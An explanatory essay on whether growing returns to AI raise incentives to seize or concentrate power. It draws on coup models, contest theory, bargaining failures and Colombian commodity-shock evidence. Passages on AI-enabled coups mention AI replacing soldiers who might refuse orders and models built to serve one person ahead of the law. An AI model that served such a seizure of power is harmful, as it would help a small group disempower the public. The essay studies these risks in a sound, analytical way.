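# Whether growing returns to advanced AI increase incentives to concentrate power

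## The claim and the terms it needs

*Power concentration* is the shift of political control to a small group that others cannot check or remove. Several researchers and funders worry that advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to it. One version of this worry is that if AI systems come to earn a large part of a country's income, whoever controls the government, or the company that runs the systems, will control far more wealth than before. More people might then think control worth taking by force or manipulation, and those who already have it might try harder to keep it.

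Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, set out the wider concern in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on. She describes how a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. They might use AI to seize existing institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or interfere with the public's ability to see what is happening. The experts she spoke to disagreed about which of these matters most. Longview Philanthropy has since offered grants for research on the possibility that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else's lives. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026, said grants would typically start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Longview admits that it has no detailed forecasts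 of how this would happen.

Neither Hadshar nor Longview bases the case on how much there is to win, so the argument about money needs to be spelled out. Hadshar comes closest, writing that the path to concentrated power could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful people more willing to take risky bets for fear of losing out.

### The chain

The claim is that as AI income grows, control of that income becomes worth more, so more people try to take or keep control, and power becomes more concentrated. Each step needs an assumption that the previous step does not supply.

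*Returns to AI* are the income that AI systems generate, whoever receives it. They include the subscription fees that a developer collects and the extra earnings of an accountant who uses the developer's software to serve twice as many clients. 80,000 Hours puts world spending on human labour at about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, and suggests that a similar share could go to AI labour once AI surpasses people at the vast majority of tasks. This assumes that AI gets that good, which Hadshar herself lists among the things that may not happen, and that the price of AI work stays near that of the human work it replaces. If developers compete hard, the price falls and much of the benefit reaches customers as cheaper services.

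For control to become worth more, a good part of the income has to be *rent*, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. If an oil well costs $20 a barrel to run and the oil sells for $70, the other $50 is rent, and the oil will be produced whoever receives it. A data centre's rent is what remains after paying for electricity, engineers and replacement chips. The income must also be *appropriable*, meaning that a new controller could take and keep it. A gang that seizes an oil terminal can sell the oil, but one that seizes a surgeons' practice gets little more than the premises and equipment, because the surgeons will go and work elsewhere. The *prize* is what a person or group would gain by taking or keeping control of a state or a company. If most of the new income from AI were like the surgeons' income, a country could grow very rich without its government becoming a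 much bigger prize.

Whether a larger prize leads to more attempts to take power depends on what else the people involved could do. The *incumbent* is the person or group in control now, and a *challenger* is anyone who might try to replace them. In a family firm, these might be the founder and an ambitious nephew. A challenger's *outside option* is what he has if he makes no attempt. For a colonel, that is his salary, his pension and his freedom. If an AI boom doubles the colonel's pay and makes his relatives rich, his outside option improves too, and the larger prize may not tempt him. The incumbent can also spend some of the new income on defence, by paying the guards better or buying off the generals. But a larger prize also gives incumbents more reason to stay in power, since a president near the end of his term would lose that income by leaving office.

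More attempts to seize power would not necessarily make it more concentrated. Attempts can fail, and a general who replaces a dictator may leave power about as concentrated as before. The record is worse in democracies. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) examines twelve successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose makers had promised to restore elections, and identifies a substantial improvement in rights after only one, in Lesotho. However, 80,000 Hours expects the people who hold power today, which in a democracy includes voters and the press, to try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. A larger prize gives them more to defend, so if everyone tries harder, power could remain about as widely spread as it was.

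There is a further gap between getting power and keeping it for good. In their 2026 framework, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a case extreme only if an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The chain above is mostly about acquiring power. A larger prize may also motivate entrenchment, but whether entrenchment works depends on other things, such as whether the ruler still needs the cooperation of generals and senior officials.

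### Prize, ease and independence

Writers on AI and politics often fail to separate three claims that involve different causes. The *prize claim* is that AI makes control more valuable, the *ease claim* is that AI makes control easier to seize, and the *independence claim* is that AI makes rulers less dependent on their citizens. Doubling a jeweller's stock gives burglars more reason to break in, while a broken lock makes it easier for them, so these are different problems even though both can lead to a burglary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), however, has a single list of risks that includes automated armies that make coups more likely, dictators who can do without a coalition of supporters, and a shrinking labour share that sends most income to owners of capital and land.

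Most of the writing specific to AI, including Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), concerns the ease of seizing power. So do the mechanisms that Longview Philanthropy names. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and judges who might refuse an order. The people who control AI could keep the best systems for themselves, or have models built to serve one person ahead of the law. These mechanisms explain how someone might succeed, but not why more people would want to try. Even without AI, some plotters have needed very few helpers. 80,000 Hours cites the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can win by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

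The independence claim is about where a government's money and manpower come from. Healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has a reason to look after them. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied the vast majority of revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point from taxpayers to officials, since AI systems that are successfully controlled do not form their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. Either change could happen without anyone seizing power.

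The question of whether growing returns to AI raise the incentive to concentrate power concerns only the prize claim. The other two claims affect how much the answer matters. Doubling the prize will hardly influence a plotter with one chance in a thousand of succeeding, but it might influence one with a chance in three. Independence makes the same AI income a bigger prize, because a ruler who doesn't need educated, willing workers no longer has to leave them a good deal of the national income.

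The governments of rich democracies control some of the largest public revenues in the world, yet 80,000 Hours notes that coups in mature democracies almost never happen. There have been very few attempts, presumably because they looked hopeless or because few people with the means to stage a coup thought it legitimate. If AI weakened those barriers, the amount to be gained could start to matter where it hasn't before.

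### Coups, slow erosion and control through wealth

People can take or keep control in several ways, and evidence about one may reveal little about another. The best-documented is the coup, which Powell and Thyne (2011) define as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They were still updating their worldwide list of coups in August 2026. They count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The list separates attempts from successes, which is useful here because a larger prize should increase attempts first. But the number of attempts is an imperfect measure of motive, because people also attempt more coups when they expect to win.

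A leader who is already in office can take more power without unseating anyone. Bermeo uses the term *executive coup* for the sudden version, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. She calls the slow version *executive aggrandizement*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, through votes, decrees and friendly courts, so that every step can be presented as the will of the people. Her main example is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum in 2010 on some two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Brookings, a Washington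 think tank, also counts interference with the independence of the civil service as aggrandizement. Bermeo judged in 2016 that coups against democracies had become rarer since the Cold War and that aggrandizement was the more common danger, though she wrote before the series of African coups in the early 2020s.

Control can also come through wealth or a company. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible United States that still holds elections. In that scenario, biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates, the candidates compete over who offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Such control may also arise unintentionally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governments coming to depend on a company's systems for critical operations, which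 gives the company political power. That case falls outside the chain, which explains only deliberate attempts to gain power.

A count of coups leaves out Erdoğan, who was already the sitting executive, and the founder of an AI company, who holds no state office. So even if high oil prices turned out to have no effect on coups, a larger prize might still encourage slower ways of concentrating power.

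### Why the evidence comes from oil and crops

No one has yet observed a country that depends on AI income. Longview Philanthropy writes only that government revenue "could come to depend on AI income", and Hadshar likewise offers a forecast. The closest present cases may be places that make advanced chips. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. But that income comes from selling hardware made by a skilled workforce, which is very different from government revenue generated by AI systems while citizens do no work.

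Researchers have decades of data on places that received a *windfall*, a rise in income that the recipients did not cause. For example, when frost ruins the coffee harvest in Brazil, growers in Colombia earn more for the same beans. Windfalls are useful to study because simply comparing oil states with other states misleads. A corrupt government may scare off every industry except oil, in which case bad politics caused the dependence on oil rather than the reverse. A *natural experiment* avoids this problem by estimating cause and effect from a change outside the subjects' control, such as a shift in the world price.

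Commodities also differ in who gets the money, and theory predicts that this strongly affects conflict. The *rapacity effect* is an increase in conflict because there is more income to take. Higher wages can reduce conflict because people with well-paid work give up more by joining a militia, which economists call the *opportunity-cost effect*. Oil money tends to reach whoever controls the wells, while money from crops such as coffee can reach many people who grow and pick them. AI income could resemble either. A *capital-like return* goes to the owners of chips, data centres and models. A *labour-like return* reaches many people as higher earnings from their own work, as when a plumber has time for two more jobs a day because an AI assistant handles the bookings.

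Oil-producing countries are also the standard examples of *rentier states*, which are funded mainly by rents rather than by taxes on their citizens' work. Their dependence on oil varies. Speaking from memory to 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put oil at about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects that all revenue will eventually come from AI systems in one way or another. If she is right, the most relevant comparisons are the few countries that depend most on oil, and states would depend on AI even more heavily than that.

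A more basic difference between oil price shocks and AI concerns the ease claim. When the oil price doubles, a colonel who wants the presidency still needs soldiers to follow him, and the president still needs loyal soldiers to stop him. AI could enlarge the prize and remove the need for those soldiers in the same decade. Because price shocks change the prize without making power easier to seize, they are a cleaner test of the prize claim than AI is ever likely to be, but they cannot show the size of the combined effect.

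## How a larger prize changes the decision to seize power

Suppose a well-connected colonel is deciding whether to attempt a coup. If it succeeds he gets the prize, if it fails he goes to prison or worse, and if he does nothing he keeps his career. The economist Caselli (2006), in *Power Struggles and the Natural Resource Curse*, built a model around this choice. His potential coup leader is someone with energy, charisma and contacts, who could use the same talents to run a business instead. Caselli's lecture slides contain a compact version of the rule this person follows. In simpler notation, he attempts the coup if

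pV − (1 − p)D > w

Here V is the prize, p is the chance of success, D is what the challenger loses if the attempt fails, and w is his outside option. The left side is the attempt's average payoff, and the right side is what he gets by staying out.

If the colonel has a one-in-ten chance of success, would lose $50 million by failing, and has a career worth $10 million, a prize of $500 million is not enough to make him try. In millions of dollars, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 50 = 5 on average, which is less than his career is worth. The prize has to exceed $550 million before he will try. If his chance of success is only one in a hundred, it has to exceed $5.95 billion, nearly eleven times as much.

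The effect of a larger prize therefore depends on whether the challenger already had reason to try and, if not, how close he was. If the prize doubles from 400 to 800, a colonel with one chance in ten of succeeding decides to try, but one with one chance in a hundred does not. If it doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, neither changes his decision, because the first already had reason to try and the second still has none. A real country has thousands of officers, officials and executives with different chances and different careers to lose. A larger prize would persuade an unknown number of them, those for whom an attempt was almost worthwhile before.

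Caselli also derives the minimum prize that would make a coup worth attempting. With a one-in-ten chance of success and a loss of 50 on failure, a prize below 450 would not tempt even someone who would get nothing by not trying. He concludes that countries with very little resource income never have coups. That is too strong, since Dahomey had a coup in 1967 without an oil industry, and people also stage coups out of grievance or fear. Caselli's main example is Nigeria, where whoever controls the state receives immense oil revenue. He counts eight successful coups there between 1966 and 1993, although the 1976 and 1990 attempts failed. Nigeria fits the model, but one country is not enough to show that oil caused the coups.

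### Several people after the same prize

The colonel's chances also depend on how hard his rivals try, including an incumbent who can spend part of the new income on defence. Economists often model such rivalries as a *Tullock contest*, in which each rival's chance of winning equals his share of everyone's total spending, as in a raffle. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that when n equal rivals compete for a prize V, each spends (n − 1)V/n², the point at which another dollar would raise his expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, while five spend 16 each, or 80 in total. Doubling the prize doubles all of these amounts.

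In this model, a larger prize leads to more plotting and more guarding, but each rival's chance of winning stays at one in n. Two generals who both double their spending on guards and bribes are as evenly matched as before. Power may still become more concentrated because of how rivals use their resources. A president who defends himself by packing the courts has weakened a check on his power, even if no one attempts a coup.

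If the prize grows more for one of two evenly matched rivals, that rival becomes more likely to win. In Corchón's formulas, when two rivals face equal costs, each one's chance of winning is his own valuation of the prize divided by the sum of both valuations. Suppose a plotter and an elected president value control equally until an AI boom doubles its worth to the plotter, who would keep the money. The president would have to leave the money in the treasury, so her valuation stays the same. The plotter's chance then rises from one half to two thirds. This assumes that the president cares only about money. If she is also determined to protect the constitution, the plotter gains less.

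Citizens who want to stop the plotter also face a free-rider problem, since each can leave the work to the others. Corchón reports a result by Esteban and Ray about contests between a small group and a large one. If the winners divide the prize, the small group makes more effort in total, provided that the burden of effort rises less steeply than the square of the effort. If each winner enjoys the whole benefit, as people do with a law they support, the large group makes at least as much effort. Ten conspirators who would split the AI revenue ten ways therefore have more reason to make an effort than ten million citizens each defending a small share. Citizens who mainly want to keep their vote might match them. There is thus less reason to expect that a larger prize will make everyone try equally hard and leave power as widely spread as before, at least where people are fighting mainly over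 money.

The same mathematics covers contests in which rivals divide the prize instead of one person taking all of it. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson, 2018) applies it to lobbyists competing for public funds. The mathematics could describe a coup or a slow struggle among ministries, companies and a president's relatives for shares of a country's AI income.

Real people do not follow the formula closely. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites laboratory experiments in which contestants together spent more than the prize was worth, in one case particularly when the prize was small. If people overspend most on small prizes, effort rises less than in proportion to the prize. Overconfidence, which seems likely among people who plan coups, may also reduce effort. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) proves that equally overconfident rivals put in less effort than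 realistic ones when each overestimates the effect of his own effort by a factor of more than n − 1, where n is the number of rivals. With two rivals, any overconfidence is enough, because each thinks he needs less effort to win than he does. So it is reasonable to expect effort to rise with the prize, but not in proportion to it.

### If everyone gets richer together

A larger prize may also attract more rivals. In one version of the contest, Corchón lets people choose between competing and doing ordinary work, and they join until the two pay equally well. The number of competitors is the square root of V/w, where V is the prize and w is the pay for ordinary work. If the prize is 100 and ordinary work pays 4, five people compete. If the prize rises to 400, ten do. But if ordinary pay also quadruples, to 16, the number stays at five.

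Likewise, if V, D and w all grow by the same factor, both sides of the coup condition grow by that factor and the colonel's decision doesn't change. Growing returns to AI therefore increase the incentive to seize power only if they make control worth more *relative to what potential challengers already have*. For example, if AI multiplies both government revenue and everyone else's prospects by ten, the prize is much larger but the incentive for a coup is the same.

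This objection holds only if all three quantities grow together, and D, the loss on failure, may not keep pace. The colonel with a prize of 500 does not try to seize power, because the attempt is worth 5 and his career is worth 10. If everything doubles, the attempt is worth 10 and the career 20, so he still does not try. If the prize and the career double but the loss on failure stays at 50, the attempt is worth 55 and he goes ahead. Part of that loss is a salary, a house and a pension, which grow with the economy. The rest is prison or death. Richer people will usually pay more to avoid those, so this part probably grows in money terms too, but there is no reason for it to grow at the same rate as government revenue.

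In Caselli's model, economic development increases both the tax revenue that a coup would capture and the profits that the coup leader would otherwise earn in business. Caselli assumes that the effect on profits is larger, so development discourages coups, and he calls this the more plausible case. The assumption is plausible for his coup leader, whose business would employ the whole country, but it could fail for an officer on a fixed salary, who gains much less from development.

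Research on civil war suggests that the scaling objection is sound but overlooks timing. Poor countries have more civil wars, and a common explanation is opportunity cost, meaning that people with low incomes give up less by fighting. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) uses a formal model to show that this explanation fails, because rebels in a poor country also have less to win. The same reasoning does explain why civil wars tend to break out when incomes suddenly fall. A drought cuts what a farmer can earn this year but hardly changes the prize, which is mostly income in later years.

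Yet Blattman and Miguel, in *Civil War*, report that low income per head and slow growth are robustly linked to civil war. If lower wages and a smaller prize cancel out, poverty must matter for some other reason, possibly because poor states are easier to fight. Collier (2009) describes modern economic theory as concerned with whether a rebellion is feasible as well as why people want one. In the coup condition, this means looking at p as well as V.

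An AI boom could raise the prize relative to the outside option, much as a drought does. If officers expect AI to multiply government revenue within a decade, control of the government is worth more to them now, but their pay hasn't changed. The boom could therefore make seizing power more attractive in the meantime, even if everyone eventually shares in it. The effect is weaker for an officer who is confident of getting his share, because he would lose it if he went to prison.

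### People who already have enough

The colonel has so far cared only about the average amount of money he can expect. Most people would not trade a guaranteed $10 million for a one-in-ten chance of $100 million, because the first $10 million would change their lives much more than the next $90 million.

This greatly changes how large the prize must be. Suppose a challenger has 10 if he stays out, is left with 1 if he tries and fails, and has a one in ten chance of success. If he cares only about his average outcome, he will try once the prize exceeds 91. But if every tenfold increase in wealth improves his life by the same amount (logarithmic utility), the prize must exceed ten billion. If the units are millions of dollars, that is many times the world's total wealth. With an even chance of success, the prize would only have to exceed 100, so a better chance of winning matters far more to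 him than a bigger prize.

A stricter version of this idea assumes that money can improve a life only up to a point. If the best life money can buy scores 100 and a failed plotter's life scores zero, a colonel whose present life scores 60 will not attempt a coup unless his chance of success is above 60%, however large the prize. If AI makes the whole country rich and his life improves to 90, he needs a chance above 90%. Sceptics of the prize claim sometimes argue along these lines. They expect that in a very rich society the people capable of staging a coup would already have nearly everything they want, so even a huge prize would add little.

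The usual reply is that wealth does not satisfy the desire for power or rank, since only one person can be president however rich the country becomes. Caselli notes that Sani Abacha, a military dictator of Nigeria, amassed a personal fortune in the billions of dollars. That is far more than he could plausibly have spent on himself, yet he stayed in office until he died. A few such people are enough to stage a coup, so the preferences of the average colonel may not matter much.

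But this reply weakens the link between AI income and the incentive to seize power. Someone who wants to be first would want that in a poor country too. Growing returns to AI add to his incentive only if they increase what a ruler can do, for example by paying for a larger army or more influence abroad, or if he measures his rank in money. So the satiation objection probably applies to many comfortable people who want only to live well. It applies less to people who want power for its own sake, but much of their motive existed before the income grew.

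### Why rivals may not share the money

Even a challenger who is tempted to fight could accept a deal instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states go to war when fighting causes losses on both sides. The same question applies to coups. Suppose control is worth 1,000, the challenger has a 30% chance of taking it, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. The challenger can then expect 240 from a coup and the incumbent 560. If the incumbent instead hands over something worth between 240 and 440, such as a ministry or a share of the AI revenue, both do better than they would by fighting. If the prize doubles, all of these amounts double and a deal is as attractive as before, so a growing prize alone does not explain why anyone would fight over it.

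One reason deals fail is secrecy. Fearon describes how Japanese leaders in 1904 knew their army was much better than the Russians believed. Proving it might have won them concessions, but it would also have revealed how they planned to win. A coup plotter is in an even worse position, because he cannot show the president that three battalions are on his side without getting himself and their commanders arrested.

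The other reason is that nobody can enforce the deal. A president who promises a dangerous general a fortune has no reason to keep paying once the general is no longer dangerous, and the general knows this. In Caselli's model, the ruler would like to promise the challenger low taxes, so that running a business is more profitable than plotting a coup. The promise isn't credible, because the ruler sets the tax after the challenger has chosen. If the ruler could make a binding promise, then in the case Caselli works out, it would prevent coups at moderate levels of resource income. When the income is very large, buying off the challenger costs so much that the ruler prefers to keep the money and risk the coup.

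In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) finds a common cause behind many such failures. Bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose a general could probably win today, but the president is replacing his soldiers with AI systems loyal to the presidency. To keep the general quiet, the president would have to promise him a large income for many years, but could stop paying once the soldiers were gone. The general may therefore seize power now, even though both men would prefer an enforceable pension. Fearon makes the same point about wars between states. A state that is growing weaker may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

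In Powell's model, if the rivals are patient and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, no peaceful deal will hold once one side expects its chance of winning to drop by more than d/(1 − d). When fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, this threshold is 25 percentage points. The threshold does not depend on the size of the prize. If this model is right, how quickly AI shifts power matters more for the risk of a coup than how much AI earns.

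A larger prize does make peace harder to keep when the costs of fighting are fixed. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Fearon shows that peace cannot hold if the advantage of striking first, measured as a difference in the chance of winning, is greater than both sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. Suppose a fight would cost each of two rival ministers 50. If the prize is 500, their combined costs are 20% of it, and peace is possible unless striking first improves a minister's chances by more than 20 percentage points. If the prize grows to 5,000, an advantage of more than two points is enough to rule out peace. So the scaling objection depends here, as it did for the lone colonel, on whether the costs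 of a failed or violent attempt grow along with the prize.

The decision also depends on how unequally the winner and loser divide the income. Powell models a faction in office that can start a foreign war to improve its chances of staying there. Suppose its country has a 70% chance of winning the war, the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and victory would raise the faction's chance of keeping office from 50% to 80%. By his formula, the faction goes to war if a party that loses office gets nothing. If that party is sure of a quarter of the country's income, the faction prefers some peaceful settlements to war. The total income doesn't affect this result either. Guaranteeing the losers a share could therefore prevent conflict even while AI income is growing fast, if someone can enforce the guarantee.

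Fearon wrote about states, which have no court or police force above them. Inside a country, courts and police can enforce many bargains, but they can't be relied on to enforce bargains about who controls them. Fearon also doubted that the fear of a first strike often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that such fears leave less room for agreement and so make other disputes more dangerous.

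*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* contains a similar argument about countries racing to build superintelligence. The first to succeed might become so much stronger than the others that they could no longer punish it for breaking an agreement, so an agreement made beforehand would do little to restrain it. The argument requires a decisive lead, since a smaller one would leave the others able to retaliate. Where such a lead is possible, even people who don't want to rule may try to take control because they fear who will get it otherwise. They are partly seeking safety, and general prosperity doesn't provide that.

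### Waiting for a larger prize

If AI income is growing quickly, a challenger may do better by waiting. Suppose that he can try only once, that his chance of success is p today and p' next year, and that the prize will grow by a fraction g in the meantime. He discounts next year's gains at a rate r, so if r is 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 to him now. Ignoring the costs of the attempt, he waits if

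p'(1 + g) > p(1 + r)

With a 10% chance of success in either year, a prize growing at 30% and a discount rate of 5%, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.105, so he waits. A fast-growing prize can therefore delay a coup. If he expects his chance to fall to 8% next year, the left side becomes 0.104 and he acts now. An officer might expect this if he hears that the president is about to purge the army. He also acts now if there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will take power first and shut him out, because his 10% chance next year then falls to 7.5%.

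However, this calculation treats the prize as a lump sum collected on the day of the coup. Control of a state brings in income for as long as the ruler keeps it. Someone who seizes power this year and holds it permanently will also collect next year's larger income, so he gains nothing by waiting unless his chance of success is improving. Waiting for the prize to grow makes sense mainly for someone who expects to be overthrown after a few years and wants to rule when income is high. Nigerian rulers were in that position for decades. If AI makes it easier for a new ruler to stay in power permanently, rapid growth in AI income is no longer a reason to wait, and rivals who expect this growth may try to take control while the income is still small.

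## Why it matters whether workers or owners earn the return: commodity prices and civil war

A farmhand deciding whether to join a rebel army, much like a colonel deciding whether to attempt a coup, compares what he could gain with what he would give up. New income in his country can change both. Oil royalties that an armed group can steal raise the gain from fighting (the rapacity effect), while higher wages for picking coffee raise the income he would give up by leaving work (the opportunity-cost effect). So the same increase in national income could lead to more fighting in one country and less in another, depending on who earns it.

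### A model of workers and fighters

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models a small country with two industries. One uses a lot of capital for each worker, as oil does, and the other uses a lot of labour, as coffee does. The world market sets the prices of both goods. People can also stop working and become "fighters", who take things from others by force. The term here covers everyone from car-stereo thieves to a guerrilla army that taxes a territory.

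Each additional fighter takes less than the one before, because fighters get in one another's way. People move between working and fighting until the two pay the same. If F is the number of fighters and A is the share of the country's income that they take, this happens when

A = wF / (rK + wL)

Here w is the wage, r is what a unit of capital earns, and K and L are how much capital and labour the country has. The wage is the fighter's outside option, as the colonel's career is in the coup condition.

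Here too, growth that raises everyone's income at the same rate does not change the amount of fighting, which depends on how much capital earns relative to labour. In one of the paper's examples, the country has 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, and fighters take a share F/(150 + F) of total income, where F is the number of units of labour that go into fighting. F is 10 if a unit of capital earns 0.6 times the wage, and rises to 20 if it earns 0.7 times the wage.

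A rise in the price of the capital-intensive good raises this ratio. The oil industry expands and the coffee industry shrinks. For each unit of capital they give up, coffee growers lay off more workers than the oil industry wants to hire at the old wage, so wages fall. In the same example, raising the price of the capital-intensive good from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts wages by about 5%, raises the return to capital by about 11%, and increases the number of fighters from 23 to 36. A real economy is unlikely to respond this strongly, but the example shows why the two effects reinforce each other, since there is more to take and the people who might take it earn less by working. A rise in the price of the labour-intensive good does the opposite.

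Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect as a higher price, even if it isn't designed to replace workers. In another example, a 5% improvement raises the country's total output, but further improvements reduce it because so many people leave productive work to fight. Even the owners of capital can end up poorer.

This argument holds only if taking things by force uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole does. Otherwise lower wages would not make force cheaper relative to what it can capture. The assumption fits a guerrilla army that needs thousands of young men with rifles, but it fits a palace coup poorly, because the wages of sixty soldiers are trivial next to a national treasury. It would also fail if machines did most of the fighting.

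In the model, a subsidy paid only to people who work, financed by a tax on capital, reduces fighting, but an equal cash payment to everyone does not, because people get it whether they work or fight. The subsidy can leave owners of capital better off even after they pay the tax, since they lose less to theft. The model leaves out prison and death, however, so it may understate how much a guaranteed income would discourage people from risking their lives.

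Fighting also changes the economy. When workers leave to fight, labor-intensive industries shrink and capital-intensive ones make up more of what remains. A country at war can therefore look dependent on oil even if oil played no part in starting the war. Natural experiments avoid this problem.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia is a good place to study this question because it exports both coffee and oil and had a long civil war. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used movements in world prices as natural experiments there. Their data cover more than 21,000 events in the war between 1988 and 2005, across more than 950 municipalities (roughly like US counties). The records come from 25 newspapers, supplemented by oral reports from Catholic priests in remote areas that the press seldom covers.

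Left-wing guerrillas, chiefly the FARC and the smaller ELN, were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries, who often colluded with the army. Both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited rural workers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum, while the FARC provided at least food and clothing. Dube and Vargas note in a 2007 draft that coffee accounted for more than a third of agricultural employment in 1998. Much of this work went to casual labourers who picked the beans by hand for up to five months a year. If the coffee price collapsed, armed groups could hire these labourers for less.

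Dube and Vargas compared changes in violence in Colombian municipalities that produced a lot of coffee or oil with changes in those that produced little or none. Comparing each municipality with its own past removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as mountains that shelter rebels. The municipalities don't set world prices, but farmers choose what to plant partly according to local conditions, so the researchers also used geography to predict where coffee would grow, and the results held.

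Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In a 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas estimate that this led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. Wages there also fell. The 2007 draft reports that the coffee price had no effect on these municipalities' tax revenue, so the amount available to steal from town halls does not explain the extra violence. The more likely explanation is that lower wages made it cheaper to recruit fighters.

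Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005. According to the 2009 draft, this increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 13% in the average municipality that produced oil and an additional 27% in the average one that transported it. Here the two possible causes moved the other way round. The 2007 draft reports that wages changed no differently in oil areas than elsewhere, while local revenue rose because Colombian law gives municipalities royalties based on the value of their production. Armed groups took this money in several ways. In one case, paramilitaries forced officials to award public contracts to particular firms, then took 30% of the money from those firms. They also stole oil by drilling holes in the main pipeline, which people called the flute because it had so many.

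These effects are moderate for such large price changes, but their direction and mechanism match the model. They also don't seem to be peculiar to coffee or oil. Dube and Vargas looked at six other exports and found the coffee pattern for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, and the oil pattern for coal and gold.

They also tested several rival explanations. The state might have hired paramilitaries to protect the oil fields, which would make the additional attacks a kind of policing. But massacres and attacks on infrastructure also increased, which is hard to describe as protection. The government might have been fighting less, but the 2009 draft reports that its own attacks increased after both price changes. Coffee farmers might have switched to coca, which is used to make cocaine, and brought drug violence to their area. But satellite images showed no additional coca planting in coffee areas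 when the coffee price fell.

Colombia had been at war for decades, so the study shows how existing armed groups reacted to prices, not why people form such groups. They were also fighting mostly over a town's budget or the oil in a pipeline. Dube and Vargas emphasise oil's effect on attacks by paramilitaries, who were not trying to overthrow the government. The guerrillas were, at least officially, though by then many observers thought they cared mostly about money. If a bigger national treasury had been the attraction, the groups that wanted to take over the state would probably have responded at least as strongly.

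### Forty-six natural experiments

Well-known papers on whether commodity prices affect civil conflict contradict each other. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, tried to combine their results. They found 376 papers on the subject and kept the 46 that used world price changes as natural experiments. They could convert the results of 37 of these, with 88 estimates in total, to a common scale.

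Blair and colleagues found that, averaged over all types of commodity, price rises had almost no effect on conflict. The estimate was −0.001 on their scale, which could easily be chance. They conclude that higher prices do not generally make the state or other territory a prize worth fighting for. But the average gives each type of commodity equal weight, and the effects differ between types in the way the model predicts.

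| Type of commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect in the studies | Expected effect, allowing for differences between places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and other farm goods | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil | 13 | 0.010 (p = 0.001) | 0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | 0.004 (p = 0.027) | 0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | 0.003 (p = 0.402) |
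| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 (p = 0.592) | 0.006 (p = 0.726) |

These figures come from the June 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. They show how much conflict changes, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. The third column gives more weight to more precise studies. The last column is based on the assumption that the true effect varies from place to place, so it is the better guide to a place nobody has studied.

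An effect of −0.021 can be large in practice. Coffee prices, for example, rose 190% between 1993 and 1998. Blair and colleagues apply their estimate to the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia, which Guardado studied in 2018, and calculate that the rise reduced attacks there by 55%.

The oil result is the steadier of the two main findings because both methods give the same answer. The crop result is less certain to carry over to new places. In the last column, its estimate is less than half as large and could be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that farmers grow crops in different ways. Blair and colleagues cite Crost and Felter, who found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, not on small farms that rely on labour. This fits the idea that the effect of prices depends on who earns the money.

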